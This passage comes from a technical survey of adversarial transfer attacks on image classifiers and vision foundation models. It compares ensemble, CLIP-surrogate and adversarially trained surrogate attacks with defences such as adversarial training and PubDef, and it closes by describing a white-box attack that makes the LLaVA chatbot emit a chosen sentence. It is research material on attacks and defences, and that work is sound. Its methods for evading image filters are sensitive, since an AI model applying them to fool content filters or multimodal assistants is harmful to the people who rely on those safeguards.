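With four surrogates and MI-FGSM, the attack success rate was 35 points lower on ViT-B than on the convolutional Inception-v4. With 20 surrogates, the gap fell to 14 points, and switching from MI-FGSM to PGN reduced it to 3. The gap narrowed partly because the success rate on Inception-v4 was approaching 100%, but the rate on ViT-B still rose by 31 points under MI-FGSM. Much of the resistance measured with a few convolutional surrogates therefore came from the choice of surrogates and attack.

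In Yang and colleagues' experiments, MI-FGSM also kept improving with 20 surrogates, although Liu and colleagues found that it stalls in large ensembles. Liu and colleagues mostly ran targeted attacks and averaged the surrogates' losses, whereas Yang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks and averaged the raw scores before calculating the loss. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

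A large ensemble needn't take more computation than a small one. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that picks four of the 20 surrogates at random at each step. Over ten steps, it uses about 18 different surrogates on average but calculates only as many gradients as an ordinary four-model ensemble. With MI-FGSM, it fooled ViT-B 77.3% of the time and Swin-B 78.6% of the time, achieving most of the improvement from using all 20 at every step.

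ViT-B and Swin-B each have fewer than 100 million parameters, so extending these results to foundation-scale classifiers is an inference. A target pretrained on web images may also have a much lower $c_t$ than an ImageNet transformer, which was trained on the same labels as the surrogates.

### Ensembles that query the target

Some ensemble attacks also send the target a few queries. They make an image on the surrogates, then use the target's response to adjust how the ensemble combines the surrogates. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some settings the surrogates were similar to the target, and in others they had different architectures or the target was adversarially trained.

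Brau and colleagues found that existing methods did not generalise to the harder settings and that querying the target brought little or no benefit. They argue that pairing targets with convenient surrogates biased earlier evaluations. Wang and colleagues also warn that the lack of a standard framework may bias comparisons between transfer attacks.

The first finding limits how far Yang and colleagues' results generalise. An ensemble that fools models similar to its members may not fool an unfamiliar target. But Yang and colleagues did test mismatched targets, and their success rates depended heavily on the number of surrogates. A small ensemble's failure is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would also fail.

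The second finding suggests that an attacker loses little by being unable to query the target, at least compared with these methods. Attackers can also improve transfer without adding surrogates. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li et al., 2025) reports that an attack using a single surrogate beat ensemble attacks.

TransferBench varies the surrogates' architectures and the target's adversarial training, but not the scale of the target's pretraining. It therefore doesn't show whether foundation-scale targets are easy or hard to attack by transfer.

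### One CLIP surrogate

A surrogate pretrained on web images might share more features with a web-pretrained target. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, an attack that uses a single surrogate of this kind, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. Its main tests, however, are on ordinary classifiers rather than web-pretrained ones. The attacker needs the names of the target's classes and a public set of images, but not the target's training data.

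The attack compares changes in CLIP's features instead of the features themselves. Let $E_I$ be the image encoder, $E_T$ the text encoder, $\delta$ the universal perturbation and $\mathcal{T}$ a random transformation. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and the chosen wrong label $t$, the attack calculates

$$d_x = E_I(\mathcal{T}(x+\delta)) - E_I(x), \qquad d_t = E_T(t) - E_T(y)$$

It then adjusts $\delta$ so that the change in the image features points towards $d_t$ and away from the other classes' directions. Subtracting the clean image's features removes quirks of the public dataset, such as a blue tint in every photograph. The random transformations rotate, shift, rescale and flip the image, and cover parts of it with blank rectangles.

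To attack ImageNet classifiers, Xu and colleagues optimised $\delta$ on images from ImageNet-21K after removing the classes in ImageNet-1K. With a budget of 32/255, the perturbation made 23 classifiers return "hen" for 67.1% of images on average. "Hen" was among the five most likely labels 95.4% of the time.

The table compares UnivIntruder with two other targeted attacks. FFT optimises each image separately, while CGNC trains a network that generates a perturbation for each image. The target columns show the share of images classified as "hen".

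| Attack | Surrogate | ResNet targets | ViT targets | Swin targets | Average over seven families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 65.3% |
| FFT | CLIP | 9.1% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| CGNC | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 27.5% | 49.1% | 66.9% |
| CGNC | CLIP | 22.1% | 60.7% | 10.7% | 28.2% |
| UnivIntruder | CLIP | 77.2% | 63.4% | 40.8% | 69.7% |

Replacing the ResNet-50 surrogate with CLIP made FFT and CGNC much worse on average, so web pretraining doesn't automatically produce a better surrogate. The exception is CGNC on ViT targets, where the success rate more than doubled. The CLIP surrogate is also a ViT, so a better match in architecture could explain this gain without any benefit from web pretraining.

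UnivIntruder, using CLIP as its surrogate, did about as well as the other two attacks did using a ResNet-50, and it did far better on ViT targets. An attacker therefore does not need a surrogate trained on ImageNet.

The budget of 32/255 is four times the 8/255 in TA-Bench, and Xu and colleagues describe perturbations at this strength as largely perceptible. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget to 16/255 reduced the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. The ImageNet success rates would probably fall too.

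The ImageNet targets came from Torchvision, a software library, and none is known to be foundation-scale. Xu and colleagues also submitted 100 photographs with perturbations of 16/255 to commercial image-search and chatbot services. They reported success rates of up to 84%, but the models behind those services are unknown.

### Many CLIP surrogates

X-Transfer combines web pretraining with a large ensemble. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (*X-Transfer Attacks*, 2025) note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 4,000 CLIP models. Calculating gradients on all of them at every step would take too much compute, so X-Transfer picks $k$ surrogates from a pool of $N$ at each step.

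Unlike the random selection that Yang and colleagues used, X-Transfer's choice depends on earlier steps. At step $t$, it gives each surrogate a score of the form

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{b\,\ln t}{n_i}}$$

and picks the $k$ surrogates with the highest scores. Here $R_i$ is a reward based on the loss on surrogate $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has already picked it, and $b$ is a constant. The second term is larger for surrogates that the attack has rarely used, so it keeps returning to neglected parts of the pool.

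The untargeted version of the attack has the same label-free objective as the attack by Inkawhich and colleagues, but uses one perturbation for all images. One of the perturbations that Huang and colleagues released is labelled "eps12", which presumably means a budget of 12/255.

Huang and colleagues report that X-Transfer clearly outperforms earlier universal attacks across CLIP models. This supports using a varied pool of web-pretrained surrogates against a web-pretrained target. But outperforming other attacks doesn't establish foundation-scale resistance, which depends on how often the perturbation fools a billion-parameter encoder. A universal perturbation also can't adapt to each image, so its success rate may understate what per-image attacks could achieve with the same surrogates.

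### DINOv2-g as the target

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* comes closest to testing this question directly. It uses 18 pretrained encoders, each in turn as the surrogate and as the target. DINOv2-g and the largest I-JEPA, a self-supervised model with 1.01 billion parameters, are the only two with over a billion. I-JEPA was trained on ImageNet, so DINOv2-g is the only foundation-scale target.

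Several of the surrogates are ImageNet-scale. The original DINO ViT-B, for example, has 85 million parameters and learned from ImageNet without labels. The researchers turned each encoder into a classifier by training a linear probe on ImageNet. They also trained a second set of layers for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel.

They compared two kinds of attack. One used the gradients of the finished classifier or segmentation model, while the other changed only the encoder's features. They measured the damage relative to a white-box attack on the same target:

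$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{\text{clean performance} - \text{performance under transfer}}{\text{clean performance} - \text{performance under white-box attack}}$$

A score of 100 means the transferred image did as much damage as one made with the target's own gradients. The published scores are averages over classification and segmentation, so they aren't attack success rates. The paper shows them as colours in a heatmap, without a number for each pair.

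Both kinds of attack transferred only occasionally, and the results were inconsistent even between encoders with the same type of pretraining. The original DINO models and the MSN family were the easiest to fool. Using another self-supervised encoder as the surrogate therefore didn't generally overcome the resistance.

The attack was weak, though, for at least three reasons. It took 50 PGD steps without momentum or random resizing, and the researchers say their adversarial images do not withstand resizing or flipping. Their standard setting also kept the overall change small, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. That is a root-mean-square change of 2.55 levels out of 255, less than a third of what a budget of 8/255 allows. They also tested classification on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, so margins are probably wide.

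Small changes to an image can fool DINOv2-g. In a separate white-box test on finding photographs of the same building, the attack cut its score on the easiest searches from 85.2 to 7.4 out of 100, and the smaller DINOv2-L's score from 87.9 to 1.0. Transfer is therefore rare because such changes are hard to find by running this attack on another encoder.

The researchers also tested the public encoder from which the target was built, which looks like an ideal surrogate. They fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet, then attacked the fine-tuned versions with adversarial images made using the originals. LoRA is a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them. The table shows accuracy on Imagenette under the feature-based attack, so higher figures mean more resistance.

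| Encoder | Original encoder | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning removed almost all of the attack's effect, even though the surrogate had the target's architecture and starting weights. This agrees with Arakelyan and colleagues' results, but *Downstream Transfer Attack* reported that a stronger attack had high success rates on fine-tuned transformers. Apparent resistance can therefore depend on the attack, even with a closely related surrogate.

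### Adversarially trained surrogates

An adversarially trained surrogate has a different advantage in that it doesn't need to resemble the target. Jiang and Chen found that adversarial images made with a robust ResNet-50 transferred better than those made with an ordinary one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether this holds for other architectures. They adversarially trained 36 models with a budget of 2/255, then chose four small ones as surrogates: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. They compared each with an ordinary version of the same architecture.

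Their attack, called MIG, averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. For pixel value $i$, it calculates

$$x_i \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{20}\,x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

and then applies momentum. This is close to the Scale Invariant Method. Awad and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and made a separate perturbation for each of 2,000 ImageNet images.

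The table shows the accuracy of four of the eight ordinary targets, averaged over the four surrogates of each kind. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Target | Clean images | Images from ordinary surrogates | Images from adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 72.8% | 24.3% | 14.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2% | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 84.4% | 51.5% | 47.1% |
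| ViT-B/16 | 83.8% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Average of all eight | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |

On average, attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates removed 58% of the targets' clean accuracy, and those crafted on adversarially trained surrogates removed 66%. The difference was much larger when the targets were also adversarially trained. The adversarially trained version of the surrogate produced the stronger attack in 27 of the 32 pairs.

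In three of the five exceptions, the surrogate was a smaller model from the target's family. Adversarial images made with an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.4%, while those made with the adversarially trained version cut it only to 22.9%. The ordinary surrogate was also more effective when DenseNet-121 was used against DenseNet-201 and ViT-Tiny against ViT-B/16. An ordinary surrogate probably works well on a related model because the two models share details that adversarial training would remove.

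Adversarially training the surrogate usually made attacks transfer better when its architecture differed from the target's. With the three convolutional surrogates, it lowered ViT-B/16's average accuracy under attack from 52.4% to 34.7%. Attackers can therefore overcome part of transformers' resistance to ordinary convolutional surrogates without adding a transformer or a second surrogate.

Awad and colleagues attribute this to shared features. They mapped which pixels most affected the predictions of two DenseNet-121 models. On a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained model relied more on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. Other classifiers probably use the bird's shape too, so an attack that disrupts that shape should transfer widely. A few such maps can't establish the cause, and Jiang and Chen's explanation, that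 robust models have less noisy gradients, also fits.

The gain on ordinary targets was much smaller than the 32 points that Jiang and Chen measured with MI-FGSM, perhaps because the attacks differed. In their experiments, random resizing removed most of the robust surrogate's lead. MIG averages over 20 copies, which could similarly smooth an ordinary surrogate's gradient and leave less for adversarial training to improve.

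None of the targets in these transfer tests is foundation-scale; the largest, EfficientNetV2-L, has only 119 million parameters. A foundation-scale classifier will rarely be closely related to an ImageNet-sized surrogate, which favours using an adversarially trained surrogate. But doing so gained only 4.4 points on EfficientNetV2-L and lost slightly on EfficientNet-B7, so the improvement on a much larger target could be small.

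## How does this resistance compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training protects a classifier against attackers who have its gradients and against adversarial images made on other models. Scale alone protects, at best, only against images made on other models. Attackers who have the gradients of ordinary CLIP, DINOv2 and Big Transfer models can fool them on almost every image.

The comparison is partly indirect. The main benchmark of transfer attacks on adversarially trained models includes no foundation-scale target, and the researchers who adversarially trained a foundation-scale model didn't test it on transferred images.

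### Transfer resistance and white-box robustness

A white-box attacker can use any image within the perturbation budget, including every image a transfer attack could produce. At the same budget, a target's accuracy under transfer attack therefore can't be lower than its accuracy against the worst possible perturbation:

$$\Pr\big[f_t(x^{adv}) = y\big] \;\ge\; \Pr\big[f_t(x') = y \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big]$$

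The right side is called robust accuracy. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it with the strongest attacks they have, usually AutoAttack. A better attack might lower the estimate.

A model can resist transferred images without resisting direct attacks, as CLIP shows. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with two of AutoAttack's methods and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 76.6% to 0% on ImageNet and was also 0% on the 14 other datasets they tried. But smaller CLIP transformers lost only 4% to 6% of their accuracy to MI-FGSM images made on a ResNet-152 with a budget of 8/255.

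This CLIP encoder has about 300 million parameters, but larger models do little better. Under the white-box attacks described earlier, Google's 965-million-parameter ResNet kept 17.9% accuracy at a perturbation of just 1/255, and DINOv2 kept 0.2% on ten easy ImageNet classes. Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't test EVA, but its CLIP versions learn from captions much as OpenAI's do, so they would probably lose most of their accuracy too.

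### What adversarial training does, and what it costs

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is a white-box attack on the current model, usually a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each update changes the weights, so the next batch needs a new attack.

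*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet and made models more robust to single-step attacks. Some of these models were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones because the attack used the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and the models learned to predict the label from the perturbation's pattern. Low error under a weak attack can therefore be misleading even after adversarial training.

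Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with three steps takes roughly four times as much as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 3 to 30 times.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 80.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 63.0% for the most robust published ResNet-50.

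Fine-tuning CLIP's finished encoder on attacked ImageNet images takes less compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested two such methods, TeCoA and FARE. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, CLIP ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy under attack rose from zero to 42.5% with TeCoA and 35.4% with FARE. But its accuracy on unattacked images from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, fell from 70.8% to 19.8% with TeCoA and 23.7% with FARE.

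*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's encoder far less sensitive to small pixel changes. In the earlier toy model, this lower sensitivity corresponds to a smaller $\|w_t\|_1$, which weakens both white-box and transferred attacks. The paper warns that the encoder also becomes less expressive. How much this hurts performance depends on the task. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 models match people's judgements of image similarity better than the originals do.

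### Thirteen attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50s, one normally trained and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Nine were transfer attacks generated on a normally trained WideResNet-50, which is similar in architecture to both targets. The other four queried the target, and two of these, BASES and TREMBA, also used several surrogates.

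The table shows success rates for eight of the attacks. Admix blends other photographs into the image before measuring the gradient. LGV trains the surrogate a little longer and attacks several of the resulting versions.

| Attack | Ordinary, 4/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | Adv. trained, 4/255 | Adv. trained, 8/255 | Adv. trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
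| DIM | 71.3% | 87.1% | 94.6% | 1.9% | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| TIM | 43.6% | 66.4% | 83.5% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.8% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 12.7% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 93.0% | 98.3% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| BASES (queries) | 81.1% | 96.1% | 99.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA (queries) | 89.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |

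With perturbations limited to 4/255, LGV, the best transfer attack on the ordinary model, fooled that model on 90.1% of images but the adversarially trained one on only 1.3%. Raising the limit to 16/255 made attacks on the adversarially trained model more successful, but more computation barely helped. Taking five times as many steps at that limit raised MI-FGSM's success rate only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

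Attacks that query the target were more effective than transfer attacks. The Square attack, which uses no surrogate and changes random squares of the image according to the target's confidence scores, fooled the adversarially trained model on 16.1% of images at 4/255. At 16/255, only three attacks exceeded 20% in this test, and all three query the target.

Djilani and colleagues define success as any change in the predicted label, which could include images the target already misclassified, but they seem to have counted only images it classified correctly. For a Swin-L, another of their targets, they report an AutoAttack success rate of 26.0%. AutoAttack lowers the model's accuracy from 78.9% to 59.6%. That drop is 19.3% of all images and 24.5% of those the model originally classified correctly, and the second figure is closer to the reported rate.

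### Do models that resist white-box attacks also resist transfer?

In a second experiment, Djilani and colleagues attacked nine published models. Eight were adversarially trained, and one combined an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. The table compares AutoAttack with TIM, a pure transfer attack. The rates for the ResNet-50 differ slightly from those in the first experiment.

| Target | Parameters | AutoAttack, 4/255 | TIM, 4/255 | TIM, 8/255 | TIM, 16/255 |
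|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.5% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 43.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 69 million | 42.9% | 2.8% | 6.1% | 17.3% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 23 million | 34.8% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 28.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 27.1% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 26.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
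| Swin-L | 197 million | 26.0% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 394 million | 25.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 7.5% |

Models that resisted AutoAttack better usually resisted transferred images better too. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness is a reasonable proxy for black-box robustness.

Size made little difference to transfer. The three ResNets had the same kind of training, and the largest has almost six times as many parameters as the smallest. AutoAttack fooled the largest less often, but TIM fooled it no less often at 4/255. Doubling the size of Swin or ConvNeXt didn't help either. Djilani and colleagues attribute these newer models' better results to heavy image augmentation and pretraining.

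The combined model shows that the proxy is imperfect. It did best against AutoAttack, but MI-FGSM fooled it on 2.0% of images at 4/255, compared with 1.3% for the ResNet-18. BASES fooled it 4.8% of the time, more often than it fooled any other target. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the model's ordinary half is vulnerable to attacks made on ordinary surrogates.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

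Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones. They used two versions of WideResNet-101 for MI-FGSM and different ensembles for BASES. All attacks in this table have a budget of 4/255.

| Target | MI-FGSM, ordinary surrogate | MI-FGSM, adv. trained surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, adv. trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 16.0% | 81.1% | 17.9% |
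| Adv. trained ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Adv. trained ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Combined model | 2.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| Adv. trained Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Averaged across all the attacks, adversarially trained surrogates raised the success rate on robust targets by 6.4 points and lowered it on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35.2 points. Consistent with this, robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates, even when the architectures differed.

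LGV was an exception because its extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness. The resulting models had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while surrogates altered by another method, Ghost, kept 51.5%. LGV therefore gained little on the robust targets but still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images.

The drop on the ordinary target seems to contradict the previous section, where adversarially trained surrogates usually worked better on ordinary targets. The perturbation budget may explain much of the difference. The earlier attacks used 16/255, but at 4/255 a strongly robust surrogate often resists the attack itself, which leaves little to transfer. The ordinary WideResNet-101 is also closely related to the ResNet-50 target, which may help its attacks transfer.

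Djilani and colleagues didn't test CLIP or other foundation models. Their results suggest that a strongly robust surrogate is a poor choice for attacking an ordinary foundation-scale target at small budgets, but this extrapolates from one ResNet-50.

### Is a large ordinary model as good as a small robust one?

The closest direct comparison is the one near the beginning, which used the same images from a ResNet-50 to attack an ordinary ViT and an adversarially trained model, neither of them foundation-scale. A stronger attack raised the ViT's error rate far more than the adversarially trained model's.

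In results from separate studies, too, an ordinary transformer and an adversarially trained model look similar under a weak attack. At 8/255, MI-FGSM images from a ResNet-152 fooled an ordinary ViT-B/16 on about 6% of the images it otherwise classified correctly, not much more than the 3.5% success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in RobustBlack. The ViT also classifies more images correctly overall, about 79% compared with roughly 61% for the ResNet-50.

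A large model's resistance to transfer attacks seems to depend much more on the attacker's method than adversarial training's protection does. At the same budget, attacks made on a ResNet-50 with TA-Bench's combination of image alterations fooled the benchmark's fifteen additional targets, which include EVA-L and EVA02-L, 47.6% of the time. No pure transfer attack in RobustBlack made on an ordinary surrogate fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than 6% of the time. The attacks differ, but RobustBlack's weren't weak, since LGV fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 98.1% of images.

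### Adversarial training at a billion parameters

Wang, Li and colleagues used their method, AdvXL, to adversarially train a transformer that meets both thresholds for a foundation-scale classifier. They trained the model, a ViT-g/14 with 1.01 billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. A frozen CLIP text encoder supplied the training signal. They then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet.

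Wang, Li and colleagues saved computation by starting with small images and weak attacks. The model saw 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336. The run still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model, the Swin-L in RobustBlack. They estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken another 20 times as much.

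The ViT-g classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the Swin-L. The smaller ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% under AutoAttack, so scaling up to the ViT-g added only 1.2 points.

Their smaller experiments also show that the benefit of model size depends on data. With ImageNet-1K alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.7% to 54.9%. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same change raised it from 58.3% to 60.5%. This resembles the earlier Google finding that larger models need more data before their size helps.

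Wang, Li and colleagues tested the ViT-g with AutoAttack but not with images made on surrogates. The AutoAttack result still gives a rough limit on how well transfer could work. If the estimate is accurate, no attack within 4/255, transferred or not, can make the model misclassify more than about 15% of the images it normally gets right. Images made on ordinary surrogates would probably fool it far less often, since they fooled the adversarially trained Swin-L only about 1% of the time at this budget. The limit does not apply at 8/255 or 16/255.

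*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies a similar method to a zero-shot classifier, ΔCLIP-H/14, which trained on attacked images throughout contrastive pretraining. This pretraining took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The model classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 60.0% under white-box attack at 4/255, where OpenAI's CLIP scored 0%.

ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is close to CLIP's, but it does worse on some other tasks. On satellite images without an attack, ΔCLIP got 37.8% right, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's CLIP. Under attack, ΔCLIP got 5.0%. Its image encoder is well below a billion parameters, and Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't report a transfer test.

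### When is transfer resistance enough?

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that defenders should worry more about transfer attacks from public models than about white-box attacks. A service can keep its weights secret, hide its confidence scores and limit suspicious queries, but none of this stops someone from using a downloaded classifier to make an adversarial image and submitting it once.

PubDef, the defence proposed by Sitawarin and colleagues, trains a model on adversarial images generated in advance against a few public surrogate models. Because these images don't depend on the weights being trained, they can be reused throughout training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef take about half the computation of ordinary adversarial training. Their ImageNet version used PGD images from three surrogates, chosen because they were trained in different ways.

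The PubDef evaluation used 264 transfer attacks, combining 24 public models with 11 methods, and measured each target's accuracy under the most damaging attack. PubDef's accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 36.2% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0% for an undefended one. Its clean accuracy was 78.6%, less than two points below the undefended model's. But a white-box attack with enough PGD steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Strong transfer resistance can therefore exist without any white-box robustness, even in a model trained to resist attacks.

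The adversarially trained model's 36.2% accuracy in the PubDef test looks surprisingly low compared with the results in RobustBlack, where transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates barely affected an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It is close to the 35.0% that such a model scores under AutoAttack. Half of the 24 public models in the test had robust training, so one of them was probably very similar to the target. The undefended model's 0% also suggests that the test included close surrogates. An attacker with a close enough surrogate may reduce accuracy almost as much as one with the target's own gradients.

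Attackers can still query a service that keeps its weights secret. On CIFAR-10, a Square attack with 1,000 queries cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to each input raised accuracy under attack to 79.8%, slightly higher than that of an adversarially trained model with the same noise, but lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. Transfer resistance combined with such measures can be worth having for a content filter that runs on a company's own servers.

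The case is much weaker when the weights are public. An attacker who can download the target doesn't need a surrogate, and attackers may also be able to extract the weights from software on a phone or in a car. Sitawarin and colleagues also point out that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate that the defender has never seen.

A system can be vulnerable even if only its encoder is public. LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images, uses OpenAI's public CLIP encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked it with white-box access to the whole chatbot and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and made it produce a chosen sentence in every test. The same attack never succeeded against versions with adversarially trained encoders.

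An attacker who has only the encoder knows less about the model than one who has the full classifier, but the attack that targets a pretrained transformer's most vulnerable layers still fooled fine-tuned versions more than 90% of the time. DINOv2 and many CLIP encoders are free to download, so a filter built on one of them could resist nearly every adversarial image made on a ResNet-50 and still fail against someone who recognises which encoder it uses.
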